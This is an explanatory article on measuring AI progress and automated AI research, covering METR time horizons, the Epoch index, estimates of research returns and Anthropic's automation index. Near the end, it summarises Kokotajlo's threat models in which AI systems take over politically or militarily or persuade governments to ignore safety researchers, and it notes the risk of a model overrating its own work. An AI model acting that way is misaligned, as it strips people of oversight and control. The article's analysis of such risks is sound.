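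People have also kept changing what they accept as general intelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. A later proposed test was to make coffee in a stranger's home. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the business professor Ethan Mollick called it a "jagged AGI", superhuman at some tasks and poor at others. The blogger Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick used the same phrase for a far stronger model in November 2026.

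OpenAI's multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft once let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. In April 2026 the companies replaced that trigger with a fixed date in 2032, according to the newsletter writer natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*.

Changing the criteria can be reasonable, because a machine may pass a test by a route its designers did not foresee. But if people revise the criteria after every success, no feat can count as a sign, which is part of Yudkowsky's argument that AI has no fire alarm. Writing down probabilities beforehand avoids this problem. Suppose someone in 2025 estimated a 50% chance that AI would pass both tests by September 2026 if a transition had begun, and a 20% chance if it had not. Passing both would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, raising a 10% belief that a transition had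 begun to about 22%. The two results should count as roughly one sign, since the same model produced both in the same month.

### The case that AGI is not a milestone

In a 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that AGI would not be a milestone even if everyone agreed that a system had reached it. They contrasted it with the first atomic bomb, which in their view was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it soon changed the world. They expect that AGI's arrival will not be as obvious and that its effects will not come as quickly.

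OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI referred to systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan object that this describes a system's effects on the world rather than the system itself, since whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients. Definitions based on humanlike understanding are hard to apply because it is difficult to observe what happens inside a system, and definitions based on test scores encourage developers to optimise for the tests. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore argue that nobody could recognise AGI from its effects until long after its release.

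The rest of the case is about speed. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread because firms had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, but it changed the world because it lasted for decades. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra relays one of Narayanan's arguments, that developers of applications such as driverless cars have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

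*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a framework, which Khoja helped write, that makes AGI measurable by scoring AI against a list of human cognitive abilities. By this measure, AI was about halfway to AGI in October 2025. Even a full score, however, would not indicate when the economy would change.

A better reply is that the real-world speed limit applies least to AI research, whose experiments run mostly on computers, so AI could transform that work first. Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this. They doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit, but accept that they could be wrong and want systems that would give early warning. They argue that AGI is the wrong warning sign, because a system might meet a definition of AGI while being far from self-improvement, or improve itself without meeting the definition. That is a good reason for someone watching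 for an intelligence explosion to prefer measures of AI research to declarations about AGI, but not to ignore capabilities.

Their claim about decades also looks less secure than it did in 2025, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But customers can buy a technology long before it raises their productivity, so this is evidence of fast adoption and only weak evidence of fast economic growth.

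### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from the testing organisation METR. Researchers and Wall Street investors study its chart for signs that progress is accelerating or tailing off, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors introduced the measure behind it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR obtains it as follows:

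1. People with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and reads off where the chance is 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

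A model's measured horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50% as the success rate. The original paper found that horizons for 80% success were about five times shorter, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of 3.2 hours at 80%, half an hour at 95% and five minutes at 99%. This supports the cognitive scientist Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. The choice of success rate does not affect the trend much, because the 80% horizons had grown at a similar rate.

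METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the horizons of successive leading models on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, then fitting a straight line. The original paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists a few rounded values that show the speed-up.

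| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The doubling times in the last column shrink, as they would under the hyperbolic growth expected in a singularity, but the last row is extremely uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the true horizon was 5 hours, the last doubling time was about 8 months and progress had slowed. If it was 66 hours, the doubling time was about 6 weeks.

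### The ceiling of 2026

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model solves some tasks and fails at longer ones. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* eventually described values above 16 hours as unreliable. Marcus replied that the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. A stricter standard would have kept the set useful for longer, but it would also have made the results more sensitive to faulty tasks, which even a perfect model may fail.

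Longer tasks are expensive to prepare, because measuring how long they take means paying someone to do them. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. An improvement from 12 hours to 24 could depend largely on guesses about how long people would have needed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's answer, which uses much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures are roughly consistent, since growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in September implies a doubling time of four months.

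If these figures are right, AI progress sped up around 2024 and has since been close to exponential. The new doubling time is slightly longer than January's figure of 89 days, but the comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks in between.

Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. When asked to design new tests for AI, they produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small samples of judgement, but choosing what is worth testing is closer to what a self-improving AI would have to do than finishing a well-specified program is.

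### Whether the horizon means what it seems to

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR timed a small, biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. A computer could score every task in the original set, none involved other agents, and few penalized mistakes. Errors in the human times affect the trend in models' time horizons less than the length of those horizons. If every recorded time were twice what it should be, every model's horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same.

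ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to test this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. One possible bias remains untested. If METR used more skilled people on harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert, and by more for the longest ones, which would change the trend's slope as well as its level.

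Data from real work suggest that the level of AI capability shown in METR's chart is far too high. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates both what AI can do and how fast it is improving.

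He is right about the level, but the evidence on the speed of progress depends on which success rate is used. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because each uses only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the data. OpenAI's staff may also have given their agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some progress. Still, a two-hour horizon is much shorter than a working week, so METR's figures are a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can take over.

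### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to address the saturation of individual tests. According to Epoch AI, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time, much as statisticians compare pupils who sat different exams. Models that took both an old, saturated test and a new one can then link the two. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130.

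The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. METR's horizons show a smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later found that the best score had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without this training.

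The ECI suggested a one-time increase in the pace of AI progress in 2024, of the kind a single new method could produce, rather than self-reinforcing acceleration. Epoch AI notes that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify, so even this increase may be narrower than it looks.

Newer figures have put the steady pace in doubt. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's 14, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential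 RSI in 2027*.

The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Counting internal models is sensible, since a singularity would appear in them first, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier part of the trend includes them too. For example, if a laboratory's internal models were always four months ahead of its public ones and progress were steady at 15 points a year, switching from public to internal models in the final year would add 5 points and make progress seem a third faster. Globaia adds that the estimate is partly subjective and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. This is the strongest reported sign of a second bend, but outsiders cannot yet check it.

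Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale measures AI capability in equal units, as a thermometer does for heat. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The same models' progress is exponential in METR's hours and linear in ECI points, and neither shape is the true one, because stretching the scale can turn a gradual curve into a straight line or the reverse.

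This undermines most claims that AI capability is growing exponentially or hyperbolically, but it matters less for the break in 2024. If progress suddenly changes speed, smoothly stretching the scale changes the size of the break but not its date. Two differently built measures both show a break in 2024, and their agreement is therefore better evidence than the shape of either curve, although they share some of the same models and use much the same kind of task.

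### A singularity on a Tuesday

Some people have tried to calculate a date for the singularity from the curvature of a trend. In February 2026 the programmer Cam Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted hyperbolas to five data series, arrived at a Tuesday in 2034, and included a countdown. He called the exercise "unhinged", but he explained his method carefully, and someone making a serious forecast could easily make the same mistakes.

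His series were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written with GitHub's Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in the previous 12 months. To each he fitted the curve

*x* = *k* ÷ (*T* − *t*) + *c*

which reaches infinity at time *T*. The constants *k* and *c* stretch and shift it to suit the series.

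Pedersen found that choosing the singularity date *T* with the smallest total error across all five series does not work. When *T* is very far away, the hyperbola is almost a straight line over the years of the data, and straight lines fit noisy data well, so the best date is always the latest one tested. He therefore looked at each series separately and calculated R², the share of its variation that the curve accounts for, at every candidate date. He took a peak in R² at a finite date as a sign of a real singularity. If R² kept rising as *T* moved later, the hyperbola fit no better than a straight line, and he did not count that series.

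Only the count of papers had a peak. Pedersen concluded that the machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them was accelerating.

The test has a serious flaw: it compares a hyperbola only with a straight line, so any series that curves upwards clearly enough can pass. For example, a quantity that doubles every year might stand at 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The curve 12 ÷ (4 − *t*) − 2 passes through all three points exactly, so R² reaches its maximum of 1 with a singularity in year 4, even though exponential growth never becomes infinite. The square numbers 1, 4 and 9 in the same years also give a perfect fit, with a singularity in year 5, although squares grow more slowly than any exponential.

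The other series had little chance of passing. An exam score and a share of code cannot exceed 100%, and there were only two data points for Copilot. Pedersen took logarithms of tokens per dollar, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, but left the paper count as it was. His finding that machines improve at a constant rate therefore depends a good deal on which measures and scales he chose. The paper count is also flawed because it can rise when more people write about AI or when "emergent" becomes fashionable.

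After a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because it depended only on the paper count. He had already shown this by removing one series at a time. The fit gave no date without the paper count, and removing any other series did not change the date.

A fairer test would compare the hyperbola with an exponential as well as a line, and repeat the fit as new data arrive. In the doubling example, the fitted hyperbola predicts a next value of 10, but the actual value is 8. Refitting to the latest three values, 2, 4 and 8, moves the singularity from year 4 to year 5, and each further year of data delays it by another year. If growth were hyperbolic, the date would not change.

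## Measures of how far AI does AI research

I. J. Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines take over the design of machines, so the most direct sign would be a change in who does AI research and how fast it advances. A high test score is less direct evidence, because a laboratory can also build a strong model with human researchers and more chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as an AI system that can develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet".

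AI research could also speed up before any economic statistic changes. Chan and colleagues point out that a laboratory can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, so even if their output doubled, national productivity figures would hardly change. Customers would see the results only when the new models went on sale.

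### When improvements speed up further improvements

Whether automated research would set off an explosion depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a machine gains by using its ability to improve itself. Economists summarise these returns in a number, *r*. It is how many times software performance doubles each time total research effort, past and present, doubles. (It differs from the exponent *r* in Ord's formula, although 1 is the critical value for both.)

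Suppose that AI does all the research and that the laboratory's computing power stays fixed. The time between doublings then changes as follows:

1. When software performance doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of performance, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last.
3. Twice as many researchers share that work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

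| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, even though AI does all the research in both cases.

If *r* is only slightly above 1, noisy data could easily hide the acceleration. At 1.1, for example, the doubling time shrinks from 12 months to 11.3 and then 10.6. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for research that AI does only in part. Its model has a "reproduction number", like that of an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. Improvements compound when this number exceeds 1. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees faster progress, and rapid progress doesn't show that it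 has.

### Estimates of *r*

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central values for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide. In two subfields the interval extends below 1, in one case to 0.38.

Chan and colleagues use the average of these central estimates to project progress after full automation. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

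This projection depends on *r* and on how much extra researchers speed up progress. In the average that Chan and colleagues use, doubling the number of researchers at a given moment multiplies the pace of progress by about 2.6. That is surprisingly high, since they warn that extra researchers may duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the pace and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The explosion would still be fast, but observers would have half a year longer to notice it.

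The estimates of *r* could be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each field, a crude proxy. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on it, which would make the estimates too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but much smaller gains in small ones. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which would make them too low.

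*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is the economist Tom Cunningham of METR, uses a simpler method. If progress has been steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors assume both have tripled each year, which gives an *r* of 1. But published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year for small training runs to tenfold a year for the whole development process. With the same growth in effort, these would imply values of *r* from about 0.4 to 2.1, so the available data can't show whether *r* is above or below 1.

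### Computing power as a bottleneck

A laboratory with unlimited AI researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run between 2 million and 200 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's systems do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. If a laboratory's chips allow 100 large experiments a week, adding researchers can improve the choice of experiments but can't increase their number.

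Whether this would prevent an explosion depends on how large the experiments have to be. Limited data suggest that software alone could not produce one if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove this constraint by itself, because it improves the efficiency of training runs and experiments equally. If researchers can learn what works from small experiments, the need for experiments would limit progress much less. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but nobody knows how far this can replace large experiments.

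AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs 55% of the computing power it did before, and even an infinite improvement in that process could only halve the original amount. Cunningham and his co-authors call the result a "growth spurt", which for a while could look exactly like the start of an explosion.

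### The share of code that AI writes

The most widely quoted measure is the share of new code that AI writes. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn, Tom's Hardware reports. The companies count this code themselves, and their definitions differ.

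These figures show that engineers work differently, but they are weak evidence of how much faster they work. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. The rest of the job also limits the speedup. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to zero, the researcher works only 1.7 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

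Gary Marcus called *When AI builds itself* a "bait and switch" because he thought Anthropic had shown faster coding under human direction, not a system improving itself. This is a fair criticism of using AI's share of the code as a measure. A better measure would cover all of the research and distinguish between AI helping with it and AI leading it.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic published such a measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

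Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained these figures. It drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades.

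An index like this can jump even when the underlying improvement is steady. A task counts towards the 26% only when it reaches AL4, so many similar tasks may start counting at once when a new model becomes reliable enough. Most of the remaining work is already at AL3, so another jump would not be surprising.

The index also does not measure speed. If Claude did the 26% instantly and the rest of the work took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up has to come from the work that people and AI still share.

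Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. A model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the level of the index, and the trend as well if newer models overrate themselves more. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the same access to internal data as its employees. The company expects them to monitor the index, but they had no part in producing the September figures.

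### A sustained twofold speed-up

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, also includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if AI progress has sustained twice its earlier pace. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not met this threshold. Zvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times at that point.

One way to apply the criterion is to ask how much more productive the staff have become and estimate how much that speeds up progress. In a survey that Anthropic published in April, its technical staff reported that Claude made them roughly four times as productive. The company estimated that reaching the threshold of doubled overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research replied that making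 researchers about five times as fast would probably be enough, which would put the reported gain close to the threshold. Redwood Research also doubts that the fourfold gain is real.

The alternative is to measure whether capabilities are rising faster, but the answer depends on when the faster period is assumed to begin. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own calculations using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Progress sped up 1.86-fold if the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came with Opus 4.6, two months before the much stronger Mythos Preview. The higher figure depends almost entirely on the jump to Mythos. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded in spring 2026 that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, because Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos.

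The first detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that the pace of progress there has roughly doubled. METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw internal data, including scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia, they ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which weakens Todd's alternative explanation. They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly because it helped human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

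Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but said this was her own view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. That is plausible if the threshold includes acceleration from all causes. If it includes only AI's contribution, METR's central estimate falls slightly short. With 80% of the extra pace due to AI, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, so AI raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the earlier rate, an increase of about 1.7-fold.

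### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the company's October figures, in which agents failed most research tasks of four to eight hours. The two can both be true if such an intern completes only some tasks that take several days, but "can do" is then a weak standard. Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, note that GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

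In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This less prominent figure may be more informative, because a company has little reason to take chips away from experiments unless it believes that AI labour is worth more. But OpenAI did not publish the share itself, so the rise could have been from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

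### Whether the loop has started

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI across the industry, and gave this as a reason to slow down, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). Anthropic itself says recursive self-improvement is "not there yet", but it uses a different definition from Amodei's. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill write that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for full autonomy. Recursive self-improvement has clearly begun by the first definition, but only the second and third would be signs of an explosion.

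Ramez Naam disagreed in his September essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, finding no acceleration in progress and reading OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's October figures undermine that reading, because its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. They don't refute his broader point, since a higher success rate doesn't show that improvement is accelerating. METR's assessment is the best evidence against him, but it covers only one company.

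Cunningham and his co-authors tried to calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index:

1. Software efficiency triples each year, which adds about seven points.
2. With an *r* of 1, research effort also has to triple each year to keep up the pace.
3. If people and chips stay fixed, those seven points have to supply the whole increase. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 15%.

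They compared this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Its models gained 16 points from February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers, to Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the reported fourfold gain in productivity were real, it would be only 9% a point. Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold of 15% a point. They therefore judge that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though they call the calculation very rough.

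An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those last four would be worth a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. The paper suggests that the effect has been growing. METR's later finding of a twofold speed-up doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were still growing.

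Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that models will become central to their own development, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear because adding agents and chips brings more repetition and waste. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark, take the possibility of an explosion more seriously. Writing in the same month as Amodei and Naam, they think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and they cite a tentative extrapolation in which it could complete months-long projects by mid-2028. They agree with Cunningham and his co-authors that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but say newer systems are "likely approaching" it.

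Even a real explosion in AI research might not change the economy at first. Cunningham and his co-authors distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but work in biology, for example, depends on slower and noisier feedback from the real world. Measures of AI research that correctly signal Good's singularity could therefore be a false alarm for Nordhaus's.

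### What outsiders can check

Every measure described here depends on data that the laboratories control. Even METR, which had unusually deep access, could not publish much of what it saw. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. This creates a dilemma, because the best evidence that research is accelerating may also show others how to accelerate it.

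Companies reveal less by reporting totals and percentages than by reporting their methods. The mandatory reports that Chan and colleagues propose would also go to independent auditors, and could include how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify what companies must measure. Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* also concludes that policymakers are justified in making some preparations, although the likely size of any acceleration is poorly understood.

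The spending figures would be especially useful because researchers could use them to test whether the loop is self-sustaining. Cunningham and his co-authors model the effect of one more point of capability on research effort as the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor they put at 0.15 to 0.3. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. The factor comes from old data, but a reported share of 5% would be hard to reconcile with a self-sustaining loop, however much of the company's code AI wrote.

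Cunningham and his co-authors also suggest evidence that is easier to collect. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most answered that extra researchers would add little without extra chips, computing power would probably be the bottleneck.

Mandatory reporting would give companies a new incentive to distort their figures. A company could impress investors by grading a task as AI-led, or avoid restrictions that apply above a certain level of automation by grading the same task as a collaboration. Auditors would therefore need to see a sample of the tasks themselves.

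## How forecasters rank the signals

If AI speeds up AI research before it speeds up the rest of the economy, growth statistics will show the transition late. Forecasters disagree about whether people who wait for those statistics would still have years to act or no time at all. They also disagree about which earlier measures deserve the most weight, and some have bet money on the answer.

### Christiano's doubling test

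The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by world output alone. According to AI Impacts, he counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years.

Growth of 10%, 18%, 25% and 30% in four successive years would slightly more than double output. Takeoff would then be slow by this definition, even if growth reached 100% in the fifth year. If growth jumped straight from 3% to 100%, takeoff would be fast.

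Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build very powerful AI, which might bring economic growth of 50% a year but not 100%. He thinks the second step will probably come years after the first. If so, people would see growth accelerate in economic statistics well before the most extreme changes.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still show up in GDP suddenly. A reply on the same page uses a simple case where AI can do everything people do, so total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

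| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

The first one-year doubling starts in year 4. Output rises by 98% over the four years before it, so this takeoff barely counts as fast. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, total output would nearly triple in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and takeoff would clearly be slow. If it grew fourfold a year, total output would rise by 50% in those four years, and takeoff would be fast. AI improves at a constant rate in all three cases.

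World output also depends on what people buy. If half of a fixed basket of goods became ten times cheaper and the other half kept its price, the same money would buy 1.8 times as many baskets. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper, the same money would buy about 2 times as many, so output statistics would hardly distinguish very powerful AI from far more powerful AI.

### Kokotajlo's reply

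The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI could cause both this and faster growth, but the two might need different abilities and take effect after different delays. He thinks the point of no return could easily come years earlier, and lists nine ways this might happen:

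1. All the important skills arrive together, and AI goes from doing little to doing everything.
2. AI systems take over politically or militarily before they transform industry.
3. They only neutralise their opponents, for example by persuading governments to ignore the researchers who warn about them.
4. People who dismiss the risks use weaker AI tools to win the same argument.
5. Rival superpowers keep their best AI off the market, so it doesn't raise growth.
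6. Persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that society can no longer deal with the problem.
7. Somebody causes a global catastrophe, which may be easier than accelerating the world economy.
8. Research tools improve so quickly that dangerous successors exist before the first useful ones have raised growth.
9. Something happens that nobody has thought of.

The second and third depend partly on cost and speed. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be worth the money as a political strategist, but it could not replace ordinary workers until it cost less than they do. Factories take years to build, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

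Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent for power shifting before output does. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. Growth picked up strongly only around 1850. The example is a good one, but the shift in power took about two centuries and was visible in ships and forts. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy. In the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported part of his case less than he had thought.

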